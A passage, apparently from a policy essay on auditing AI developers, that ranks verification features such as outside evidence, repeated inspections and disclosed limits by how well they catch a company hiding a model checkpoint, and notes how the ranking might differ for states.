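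Outside evidence ranks fifth mainly because of its cost. The 0.33 in the table depends on an arbitrary 50% chance, and a company that could always keep the bad checkpoint off the list would reduce p to zero. If auditors have specific reasons to doubt a declaration, outside evidence should move to the top. Repetition ranks below it because inspecting the wrong checkpoints four times is no better than inspecting them once. Disclosed limits do not raise p, but they take so little effort to include that a company needs a good reason to leave them out.

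The table leaves out low false-alarm rates and managed access because they mainly keep honest actors willing to take part. A regime without them could score well on every row and still drive honest companies away.

The order would probably be different for states. A surprise visit to a military base by a rival's inspectors could expose far more than a surprise request for an AI developer's model checkpoint. Satellite pictures and suppliers' records expose less and do not require the state to admit inspectors, so outside evidence may be the easiest feature for a frightened but honest government to accept.
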